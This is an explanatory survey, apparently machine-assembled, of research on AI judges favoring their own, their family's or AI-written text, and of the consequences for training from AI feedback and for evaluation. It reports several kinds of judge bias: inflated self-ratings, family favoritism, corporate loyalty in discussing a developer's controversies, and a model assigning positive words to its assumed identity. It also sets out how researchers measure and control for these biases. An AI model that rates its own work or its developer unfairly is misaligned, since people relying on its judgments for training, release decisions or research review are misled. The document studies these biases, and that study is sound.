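# When AI Judges Favor Their Own or Other AI Work: Consequences for AI-Feedback Training and Automated Alignment Research

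## How AI judgments enter the training and checking of AI

Large language models are programs that produce text, and since 2022 developers have also used them to grade it. They show a model a question and one or more answers, ask which answer is better or how good it is, and treat the reply much as they would a human rater's opinion. A model used this way is called an "LLM-as-a-judge", or just a judge. Judges now help to train other models, to test them and to review research. Some judges rate their own text, the text of related models or AI-written text in general higher than its quality warrants. The harm this favoritism can do depends on how the judgments are used, and one of their first uses was in training.

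### Learning from human comparisons

A newly built language model only predicts the likely next word in a text, which is a different task from following instructions helpfully and safely. The standard remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model on people's choices between answers, because people can often recognize a good answer even when they cannot write a formula for one.

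*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version that became the template. OpenAI researchers hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers, and fine-tuned the company's GPT-3 model on those examples. The fine-tuned model then wrote several responses to the same prompt, and the contractors ranked them from best to worst. These rankings covered about 33,000 prompts.

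Next, the researchers fitted a reward model. This is a second network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Training adjusts it until its numbers reproduce the raters' choices as well as possible. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores come out at 50%, and a lead of one point corresponds to about 73%.

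In the last step the reward model took over from the contractors. The policy, meaning the model in training seen as a probability distribution π over possible responses, wrote new responses. The reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted probability toward the ones that scored well. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, writes the goal as maximizing the average of

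r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ).

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model π₀, usually the policy's starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the policy can drift toward writing odd text that the reward model overrates.

The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. But humans never compared most of the responses rewarded in the last step. Their preferences entered training through a limited set of comparisons, so a developer who wants to replace the raters only has to change who makes those comparisons.

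### When a model does the comparing

AI feedback is the general term for training signals that come from a model instead of human raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes this as replacing the probability that a human prefers response y₁ to response y₂ with the probability that an AI does. The result then depends on how closely the AI's preferences match human judgment and on how the AI's bias affects later learning.

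In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without collecting any human labels about harm. They replaced those labels with AI judgments based on roughly ten written principles, the "constitution". In the first stage, the model answered a provocative request, such as one for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, then criticized its answer in light of a principle and rewrote it. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. In the second stage, that model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and an AI judge answered a multiple-choice question about which one better fit a principle. Those answers became the comparison data for harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons still came from people, so the reward model was trained on both human and AI judgments. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones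 trained on human harm labels. Bai and colleagues also warned that such methods further automate decisions and may well obscure them.

A year later, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used an off-the-shelf model from Google's PaLM 2 family as the labeler. For summarization, they showed it a text with two candidate summaries and recorded the probabilities it gave to the answers "1" and "2". Because the order of the candidates can sway a model, they asked again with the order reversed and averaged the results. Human evaluators preferred the policy trained on these labels to a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time, against 73% for a policy trained on human labels. In a direct comparison, they preferred the two policies equally often. In another variant, the labeler scored responses from 1 to 10 during training, and these scores served directly as the reward,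 without a separate reward model. For helpful dialogue, that labeler was the exact model the policy started from, and the policy still improved.

These tasks were summarization and chat, where a person can usually check the output by reading it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reports more mixed results from later work on broader sets of tasks. In that work, the best arrangement sent the difficult comparisons to people and most of the rest to AI.

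In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model being trained judge its own responses. After initial training on human-written examples, the model wrote four candidate responses to each new prompt and scored each one out of five three times. The researchers averaged the scores and paired the best response with the worst. They then updated the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one without using a reward model. The updated model wrote and judged the responses for the next round.

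From the first version to the third, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as graded by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, but its mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve. The scoring instructions explicitly rewarded AI-sounding text, reserving the fourth point for a response "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective".

### Current practice

According to Lambert, AI feedback had become a default method by 2026, and Anthropic still uses Constitutional AI. AI feedback has not fully replaced human data, which many in the industry regard as a major technical advantage. For mathematics and code, developers often need no judge, because a program can compare the answer with a known solution or run tests. For medical advice, research reports and much else that no program can check, developers have turned to rubrics.

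*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria that a grader can check independently. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Its criteria include whether the response includes exactly five artifacts and whether its language is engaging. A judge has little room for favoritism when counting artifacts, but plenty when deciding whether language is engaging.

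Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such lists into training signals for medicine and science. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt with a reference answer to guide them. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged the responses. In the explicit version of the method, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that a response meets:

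r(x, y) = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and wⱼ is that criterion's weight. Suppose a rubric has one essential item (weight 1.0), one important item (0.7) and one optional item (0.3). A response that misses only the optional item earns 1.7 out of 2.0, or 0.85.

A looser version, in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single overall rating, did better still. Compared with rewards from a judge that had no rubric, it improved scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, and by up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions. The smaller figure is arguably more informative because the science questions have fixed answers, whereas GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded HealthBench.

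Some developers now also use the policy as the judge. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the large Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes replacing the conventional reward model for tasks that are hard to verify. The network that writes the responses also evaluates them using rubrics, and training improves both skills together with only a small set of human annotations. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) presents a similar method for medical questions, with lower training costs as one advantage. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method that trains the rubric writer jointly with the policy, so the judging criteria also come from within the training process.

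*DRACO* (2026), a paper on a method for training agents on long tasks, tests how this substitution affects the quality of the judgments. The researchers took the judging prompts from a training run, sent them again to the model in training, and compared its replies with those of GPT-5.4. The model applied a rubric nearly as well as GPT-5.4 but did less well at the judge's other jobs. The comparison measured agreement with GPT-5.4, not with people.

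### Where the judgments go

When a judgment serves as a reward, a program called the optimizer uses the score to adjust the policy's weights, which changes the responses the policy is likely to produce. A person may never look at the score. If the judge favors a certain kind of text, the policy receives a higher reward for writing it.

Judges also give verdicts on other models, and Lambert notes that AI feedback is far more common in this role than in training. People usually read these verdicts, at least as a summary. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists leaderboards and quality control among the uses. A customer may use the verdicts to choose a product, and a developer may use them to decide which version of a model to keep. Yuan and colleagues, for example, saved a copy of their model every 200 training steps and had Claude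 2 compare its answers with those of the previous copy to decide when to stop. The stakes are higher when a developer must decide whether to release a new model that an AI auditor has examined.

A verdict can be open to inspection, although people may not actually inspect it. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) contrasts a reward model, whose scores typically feed an optimizer, with a frozen measuring instrument whose verdicts people can audit.

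Finally, an AI judge can review research. It may score a paper for a conference, or pick the most promising result from a batch of experiments that AI agents have run. An editor, a research manager or another agent may use that judgment to help decide which findings to trust or build on and which lines of work to continue. When the work is alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, a mistaken approval can affect how developers train and check later models.

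### Why developers use AI judges

The most obvious reason to use AI judges is that they cost less than human ones. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human comparison costs about a dollar, and sometimes more than ten, while one from a capable model costs less than a cent. Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 to have two AI judges score 2,000 answers and estimate that human annotation would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. Training needs far more judgments than that. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt, and their medical set has about 20,000 prompts, so one full pass produces about 320,000 responses to grade. At a dollar each, human grades for this one modest experiment would cost about $320,000. AI judges also make it easier for developers to change the grading criteria. Bai and colleagues could alter a principle without collecting new human labels.

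Some tasks are laborious to rate. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes an AI agent that writes long research reports. Checking one report against a full rubric would take dozens of calls to a large model, which was too expensive at scale, so the team trained a dedicated judge on scores from a stronger one. They also found that AI judges and human experts agreed less about criteria that a report met only in part, and decided to give no credit for partial success.

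Other tasks may be beyond human raters. Yuan and colleagues argue that human preferences limit what a model can learn, and that superhuman systems will need superhuman feedback. Bai and colleagues set two conditions for such feedback. The supervisor's ability must keep pace with that of the system it supervises, and the supervisor must stay aligned with people's goals. A judge that favors its own kind of text could have the ability but still not be aligned with those goals.

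Human raters also often disagree about complex reasoning and code, as Song notes, which limits what a reward model can learn from them. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data "low-noise and high-bias". Noise tends to cancel out over many comparisons, but bias does not.

In one example from Yang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, were asked for a very easy way to clean a showerhead. Both recommended filling a plastic bag with white vinegar, securing it over the showerhead and letting it soak. Claude added a short caution about the finish, and Kimi suggested an optional scrub with a toothbrush. The study's two AI judges gave the answers average scores of 9.25 and 9.375 out of 10, a gap the researchers treat as measurement noise.

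Suppose a developer puts this pair into a preference dataset and asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 which answer is better. If it picks its own, the dataset gains an entry with the prompt, the winner and the loser. A standard entry doesn't record how close the call was or that the judge wrote the winner. Over many such pairs, human raters with no preference for either style would split about evenly, and a reward model trained on their choices would learn to score the two styles alike. If the judge picks its own text 60% of the time, a reward model that fits those choices with the Bradley–Terry formula would score the judge's style about 0.4 points higher.

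## Kinds of favoritism, and when preferring one's own work is justified

The two showerhead answers were about equally good, so consistently preferring either one would have been favoritism. In most pairs, though, one answer is better, and a judge that picks its own may be right.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) took the term "self-enhancement bias" from research on social cognition to describe judges that favor their own answers. Because their data were limited and the differences small, they could not tell whether the models they tested had the bias. Many later papers report the bias in models but disagree about its size, partly because they measure different things under the same name.

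### Four kinds of favoritism

Own-model preference, which most papers call self-preference, occurs when a judge rates its own outputs above those of others. These outputs come from the same model, usually in a separate conversation that the judge cannot see. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen line answer 620 questions from practicing US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers, which were shown in random order and without names. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places.

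Family preference is favoritism toward models that share the judge's developer, base model or training data. To isolate it, a study has to leave out the judge's own text. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, did this with four open-weight model families, and each family's judge still gave its relatives' answers extra support. In Ansari and colleagues' study, judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than outsiders did. Half of those rankings concern the judge's own answer, so the figure mixes self-preference with family preference. If it weights all the rankings equally, combining it with the 1.22 gives a lift of about 1.4 places for a judge's own answer and 1.2 for its sibling's, measured against judges from other families, which would make a judge from the same company only slightly more neutral than the model that wrote the answer.

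AI-favoring judgment is a preference for AI-written work over human work of equal quality, whichever model wrote it. Researchers test for it by having models choose between, for example, a human-written and an AI-written description of the same product. Comparing only AI-written texts cannot reveal it, because every candidate benefits from it.

The label effect is a change in score caused by what the judge is told about who wrote a text, whether true or false, while the text itself stays the same. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that a "self" label alone can shift scores. In the medical study, however, showing the authors' names slightly reduced the judges' preference for their own answers.

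Several kinds of favoritism can operate at once. Suppose a Claude model compares an essay by an older Claude model with one by a student, both with names attached, and picks the Claude essay. The cause could be a preference for its own model family, a general preference for AI writing, the names or the essay's quality. Hiding the names would remove their effect. Replacing the older Claude's essay with an equally good one from a GPT model would remove the family connection but not any general preference for AI writing.

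### Favoring AI as a topic, or favoring a company

Two other tendencies sound similar but do not concern who wrote a text. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested whether models favor AI as a subject by asking 11 models for five ranked recommendations about investments, studies, careers or startups, in prompts that did not mention AI. An AI-related option appeared in 75% of the lists and usually ranked first in those lists.

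No one knows how often AI should appear in such a list, so the researchers called this result "prominence" and looked for bias in estimates they could check. Compared with US wage records, the models overestimated salaries by 11% for AI jobs and 3.5% for closely matched non-AI jobs. Changing only the job title to an AI one raised the estimated salary by about 10%, but the AI jobs in those matched pairs paid only 2.7% more. The models also overestimated the number of degrees and other credentials from AI programs by 28% relative to neighboring computing programs.

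A model biased toward AI as a subject might overrate a human's business plan for an AI startup, but that bias would give it no reason to overrate an AI-written poem about gardening. A model that favors AI-written work would be expected to overrate the poem.

A model may also favor the company that built it. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, gave 206 negative news stories about seven companies to 21 models built by those companies and scored how favorably the models discussed them. In this preregistered test, models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own developer's controversies more favorably than those of other companies. The researchers found no evidence of this for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

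A model can show this preference based on a name alone. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) gave GPT-4o a false identity as Gemini, Google's model, in a word-sorting task. In three of four versions of the task, GPT-4o then assigned every positive word to Gemini and every negative word to GPT, although it had no text by either model to judge.

A model can also favor its own text without favoring its developer. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models how likely the AI bubble was to pop and mentioned that the user might invest in a particular AI company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no bias toward their own company on this task, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. But in the medical study, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked its own answers 0.68 places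 higher than the other judges did, and the two GPT models favored their own answers most.

Even the investment result may not show favoritism, because AI companies carry different risks and an unbiased forecaster might also give different numbers for them. A difference in treatment shows favoritism only when the things compared deserve equal treatment, which is often hard to establish for written answers.

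### When the judge's answer really is better

The simplest measure of self-preference is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer. In the medical study, the win rate mostly tracked the quality of the answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers, but all eight judges together also put Opus first 69% of the time. The smallest model, Qwen 3.8 27B, preferred its own answer in only 18.8% of comparisons. Its answers were the weakest of the eight, yet it still ranked them 0.32 places higher than the other judges did.

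A hypothetical example shows what a better measure has to distinguish. A judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 prompts, and an infallible referee marks the better answer for each prompt.

| | Judge picks its own | Judge picks the rival's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own answer is better | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| The rival's answer is better | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The judge's raw self-preference is 70%, but 55 of those 70 choices are correct. The other 15 are undeserved wins, which can occur only in the 40 pairs where the rival's answer is better. The unwarranted rate is therefore 15 in 40, or 37.5%.

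The judge's 15 mistakes don't by themselves measure favoritism, because every judge makes some mistakes. Suppose a second judge, with no connection to either author, picks the inferior answer in 12 of the same 40 pairs. Then only the excess, 3 in 40 or 7.5 percentage points, counts as favoritism. If the second judge also made 15 mistakes, there would be no evidence of favoritism. The comparison has to use the same 40 pairs because these are the prompts on which the first judge wrote the worse answer, and they may well be harder than the rest.

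We also cannot tell which 3 of the 15 choices were biased. Favoritism shows up as a rate over many comparisons, so reading a single verdict, or the judge's explanation of it, will rarely reveal whether the judge was biased in that case.

In a preference dataset all 15 mistakes are wrong entries, but the ordinary ones act mostly as noise and the excess acts as bias.

Real studies have no infallible way to tell which of two open-ended answers is better. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem with the showerhead answers by choosing pairs in which neither answer was better, so any consistent preference was unwarranted. Eight of their 20 judges favored their own answers and nine favored the other model's, according to the survey *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026). *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead used questions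 with known answers, and found that much of the self-preference of strong judges was warranted because their answers were correct.

### Keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge

If several models each write answers and each judge everyone's answers, the results form a grid with one row per author and one column per judge. Żatuchin breaks such a grid down with an additive model. If y(i, j) is the average score that judge j gives to text from model i, then

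y(i, j) = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ·[i = j] + error,

where the bracket equals 1 when the judge and the author are the same model and 0 otherwise.

The term μ is the average score across all judges and texts. In Żatuchin's data, the score is the share of choices in which a judge picked a model's text over a human's, so a general preference for AI writing would raise μ without changing the other terms.

The generator effect, aᵢ, is how well model i's text does with judges in general. It includes quality and anything else that all the judges reward. For instance, Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places. The statistical model cannot be used to determine whether longer answers were better or only looked better.

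The judge effect, bⱼ, covers habits that affect all the work a judge scores, such as strictness. Without this term, a strict judge can seem to underrate its own work even when it favors it. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own medical answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. Terra probably marks all answers harshly, but its own less harshly.

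The remaining term, γ, is the own-model premium. In a complete grid, the best estimate of γ is the average of the cells where models judge their own work minus the average of all the other cells. Within each of these two sets of cells, all models appear equally often as author and equally often as judge, so a strong writer or a lenient judge raises both averages by the same amount.

Żatuchin tests whether the premium could be due to chance by shuffling which judge counts as "self" for each author. With five models, there are 120 possible arrangements, and a real premium should be larger than nearly all the premiums calculated from these arrangements. In data from experiments on choosing between human and AI text, the premium was about two percentage points and could easily have been due to chance.

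The medical study's figure of 1.22 places comes from the same calculation, done with ranks. A judge that moves its own answer up must push others down, so with eight answers, a gap of 1.22 places corresponds to each judge moving its own answer up by about 1.07 places and the other seven down slightly.

Awuni and colleagues show how much the correction matters. They had four judges compare answers from four model families in every pairing and in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in all. A common measure of bias is how much more a judge supports its own family than it supports the others. In this study, that gap closely tracked the quality of the families' answers, with a correlation of 0.95. It made the Qwen judge look strongly biased, at 16 percentage points, and the Yi judge look neutral.

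The researchers then held the answers fixed and compared the judges. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges. Yi's weaker answers received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both judges therefore supported their own family's answers 7.6 points more than the other judges did. The Yi judge had looked neutral only because this extra support raised weak answers to about average. Across the four families, the difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

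Self-preference can disappear under controls of this kind. According to Żatuchin, Chae and colleagues found that it disappeared on three of four rubric dimensions after they controlled for quality and each judge's strictness.

A premium may also be justified. The additive model compares a judge with other judges, and a judge could favor its own text because it detects a merit that the others miss. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers nearly three places higher than its peers did, but physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so nobody yet knew whether its rankings were less accurate than theirs.

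Agreement with a passage's content can also be mistaken for favoritism. In data from Tan and colleagues (2024), four models answered questions using either a retrieved passage or one written by a model. Żatuchin's method gives a 15-point premium for the model-written passages. But a passage that a model wrote about a factual question restates what the model would already answer, so a reader may prefer it for its content rather than its style or authorship.

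Finally, a bias that all the judges share ends up in the average or the generator effects, where it cannot be distinguished from quality. Adding more judges of the same kind would not expose it.

### Comparing the judge with gold judgments

Measuring unwarranted self-preference directly requires an estimate of which answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this estimate a gold judgment and defines the DBG score as the difference between the judge's verdict and the gold judgment.

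Their derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry formula. Let δ be the true quality gap between the judge's answer and the rival's, and let b be the extra credit that the judge gives its own text. A fair judge would prefer the judge's answer with probability σ(δ), and the actual judge does so with probability σ(δ + b). Averaged over all prompts,

DBG = average of [ σ(δ + b) − σ(δ) ].

In practice this is the win rate the judge gives itself minus the win rate the gold judgments give it. In the invented example the score is 70 − 60 = 10 points. This subtracts the 5 undeserved losses from the 15 undeserved wins, so a judge that made 15 mistakes in each direction would score zero.

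In one of the study's cases, the correction changed which model appeared to favor itself. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared its answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it gave itself 52.3% of the wins, while Llama split the wins evenly. The gold judgments gave Qwen 54.5%, so Qwen had slightly underrated its own answers and Llama had overrated its own by 4.5 points.

Two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Google's gemma-2-9b-it, both clearly favored their own answers when judging the same set of answers from the two models. Llama gave itself 61% of the wins and Gemma gave itself 66%, while the gold judgments gave Llama 48.6% and Gemma 51.4%.

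A judge's DBG score depends on both its bias and how close the compared answers are in quality. If b is 0.4 and the answers are equally good, the judge's win rate rises from 50% to about 60%, for a score of about 10 points. If the judge's answers are better by three points on the same scale as b, the same bias raises its win rate only from 95.3% to 96.8%. A judge that is usually compared with weaker models can therefore have a low score and still substantially favor its own text.

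Chen, Wang and colleagues took their gold judgments from the majority vote of three AI models unrelated to the judges under test (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3). They checked these votes against human annotators on 100 prompts for each of three model pairs. The annotators agreed with the majority vote on 74% of individual comparisons, and the overall win rates from the two sets of judgments differed by 1.5 to 3 points.

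That is good enough to detect a bias of 12 or 15 points, as between the small Llama and Gemma models, but too coarse for the two-point scores the study also reports. Like any group of AI judges, the panel may also share the judge's biases. If all three models overrate AI-sounding prose as much as the judge does, the subtraction hides that bias.

### Comparing the judge with itself when it is unsure

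Gold judgments identify the 15 undeserved wins, but they do not show how many of those wins are ordinary mistakes. A judge that could not answer a question correctly may also be unable to recognize a correct answer. The conference summary of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* gives the example of a judge assessing translations into a language it handles poorly. Its verdict is close to a guess, and some guesses will favor its own text.

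Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), who wrote that paper, built a control for this. They take a question on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own. Then they replace the judge's answer with one from another model that also lost to the reference, and ask the judge again. The question is still hard and the reference answer is the same, but the judge no longer has an answer of its own to favor. The measure is

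Δ = P(votes for its own inferior answer) − P(votes for another model's inferior answer),

averaged over the questions. An outside judge, like the disinterested one in the 100-pair example, might make fewer mistakes simply because it is more skilled. Here the judge stays the same and only the author changes, so skill cannot explain the difference.

The team applied this control to four earlier lines of research, covering 37,448 comparisons. Only about half of the reported cases of self-preference remained statistically significant. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured effect.

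Models differ in how much they favor their own wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Google's Gemma-2-27B gave its own wrong solutions an average probability of 42.7% against correct ones. It gave other models' wrong solutions 41.3%, so it showed almost no favoritism. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62.0% and those of other models 42.7%. This 19.3-point gap is large, but it is based on only 50 questions.

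The 89.6% is an average of percentage reductions, some of which exceed 100% because the judge preferred other models' wrong answers to its own. A given judge can therefore keep more than a tenth of its bias, as Qwen2.5-72B did on MMLU, where it kept almost a third of its measured effect.

The control may have a gap, because the judge might prefer its own wrong answer when the error behind that answer also affects its judgment, while the replacement is wrong in a different way. The team repeated the analysis using only replacements with the same wrong answer, and the results were consistent but noisier. A replacement from the judge's own model family raises a different concern, because any preference for that family would count as part of the baseline. For open-ended tasks, the team again relied on AI judges to decide which answers were inferior.

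The control therefore gives good reason to distrust raw figures from earlier studies, including raw unwarranted rates. Smaller effects remain in about half the cases after the control is applied, and these are the ones a developer using the judge for training would need to worry about.

### Letting a program decide

When a program can check the text, it can supply the gold standard in place of humans or AI judges. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, used IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as "respond in all capital letters". A model wrote a draft, and IFEval's official checker confirmed that the draft broke an instruction and that a small edit would fix it. The researchers then asked whether to accept the edit, both of the model that wrote the draft, in the same conversation, and of a model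 from another family that had not seen the draft before.

The rejection rates gave no evidence that models defend their own writing. Across 85 drafts from four mid-tier models, authors rejected 15.3% of these valid fixes and fresh models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7) is compatible with no effect. When authors rejected a fix, they almost always pointed to a flaw in it, such as a broken rhyme scheme, and in only one of 39 cases said they preferred the original. GPT-4o mini, one of the four models tested, sorted these reasons.

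Taken at face value, the interval allows only a small self-preference, under three points. Guey and Bougault are more cautious and say they cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. One reason for caution is that the comparison does not remove the judge effect. The four author models rejected fixes to their own drafts at nearly the same rate, between 13.7% and 17.5%, while the fresh models' rates ran from 8.8% to 43.6%, depending on which models were judging and whose drafts they read. When the fresh models reject many fixes, an author model can look open to correction even if it is somewhat protective of its work. For GPT-4o mini, whose drafts went to fresh models that rejected few fixes, the gap was +4.9 points, with an interval reaching +14.7.

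A preference as large as the 3.4- to 8.4-point family lifts that Awuni and colleagues measured could therefore have gone unnoticed. The task also leaves little room for taste, since a response is either in capital letters or not. Guey and Bougault did not test revisions of style, argument or factual accuracy, for which a developer has no such checker and is more likely to use an AI judge.

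## Why a judge favors its own text

If a judge favors its own text without being told who wrote it, something in the text must be raising the score. Researchers have proposed that the judge recognizes its own writing, that it overrates any wording it finds familiar, or that it shares the writer's mistakes. Another proposal applies to judges that are told, correctly or not, who the author was. The cause matters for training because each one rewards the policy for something different.

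### Recognizing its own writing

According to the self-recognition account, a judge gives its own text extra credit because it recognizes the text as its own. Recognition here means only that the model does better than chance when asked which text it wrote, so it does not require a sense of self.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this with news summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarized 1,000 articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also supplied human-written summaries. The researchers then showed each model one of its own summaries next to one by a human or another model. They asked in separate prompts which summary was better and which one the model had written, and averaged the answers over both orders of presentation. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the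 time. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the GPT models.

To find out whether recognition drives preference, the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, using pairs from 500 articles, and tested them on the other 500. Accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference rose with it roughly linearly. Fine-tuning on one collection had a similar effect when the models were tested on the other.

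Fine-tuning could have changed something else, so the team also trained copies on unrelated tasks. Some learned to pick the summary that was longer, had more vowels or was more readable, and others learned to answer "1" every time or to answer at random. Their results fell on the same line. The team also checked whether fine-tuning had simply improved the models' own summaries, but evaluators slightly preferred the ones written before fine-tuning.

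The line shows that the two scores move together, but not that one causes the other. Both scores come from nearly identical prompts about the same pairs of summaries. Anything that makes a model more decisive can push both scores away from 50%, and fine-tuning did make the models more confident. Panickssery and colleagues present their results as evidence for a causal link, not proof, and they had no human ratings to control for quality.

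Roytburg and colleagues later applied their control to the same summary tasks, using GPT-5 to decide which summaries were worse. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed no excess self-preference. They voted for other models' worse summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often than for their own worse summaries. The fine-tuned models were not tested in this repeat.

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, used a different test, modeled on the security questions companies use to verify customers. Ten models wrote questions meant to reveal which model had answered, such as a request to choose any entity and describe three of its powers. All ten then answered the questions without being told their purpose, and each had to pick out its own answer from two, three or five. When the choice was between answers from Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5, Opus chose its own about 88%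 of the time, which could be recognition, but GPT-3.5 chose its own only about 30% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

When asked which answer they had written, weaker models generally picked the answers of stronger ones, and the resulting ranking resembled a public leaderboard. The pattern was similar when the researchers asked which answer the models preferred. So the models apparently chose the answer they considered best even when asked which one was theirs. If the models in the summary experiments did this too, recognition and preference would have been correlated because both questions measured the same thing.

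In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Given a text and a list of ten possible authors, the models named the right one 10% to 11% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. In their written reasoning, the models often linked good writing to these families. In one case, GPT-5 attributed a Gemini text to Claude because of the phrase pattern "not merely X but Y", although Gemini used "not merely" the most of the ten models. The researchers conclude that self-recognition is probably not the main reason for self-preference.

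That test may understate how well models recognize their own text. Naming the author of a single text is harder than comparing two, and GPT-4 in the summary study nearly always denied authorship when it was shown only one. Developers may also have trained commercial models not to claim text as their own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Laine and colleagues found self-recognition clearly above chance in some models.

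The best recent evidence for the recognition account comes from code. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether a program would pass each of a set of hidden tests. For tests the program had failed, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own code with how often it wrongly passed code from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Across nine open-weight judges, the ratio was 1.88 for code that the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for its own code that it did not identify. For simple instructions such as "no commas", the ratios were much closer, at 1.16 and 1.09. The large gap for code has another possible explanation, which follows from Davidson and colleagues' result. A judge that finds a program convincing may both pass it and claim to have written it.

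If recognition does cause the bias, training would reward responses for resembling the judge's own writing, and a policy from another developer could gain by imitating the judge. When the judge scores only its own samples, however, a bonus that applied equally to all of them would cancel out, because training depends on differences between scores. The bias would then affect training only if some samples looked more like the judge's work than others. Any training that made a model better at recognizing its own text would also make it a more biased judge, even if the training had another purpose.

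### Familiar wording

A judge could also favor its own text without identifying it. Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and mostly choose tokens they consider probable. A model's own text therefore tends to look probable to it. The usual measure is perplexity. For a response y of n tokens to a prompt x,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) ),

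where p is the probability that the judge gives each token after reading everything before it. If that probability is typically one half, the perplexity is 2. If it is typically one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Low perplexity means familiar text, and a judge that overrates all familiar text will overrate its own.

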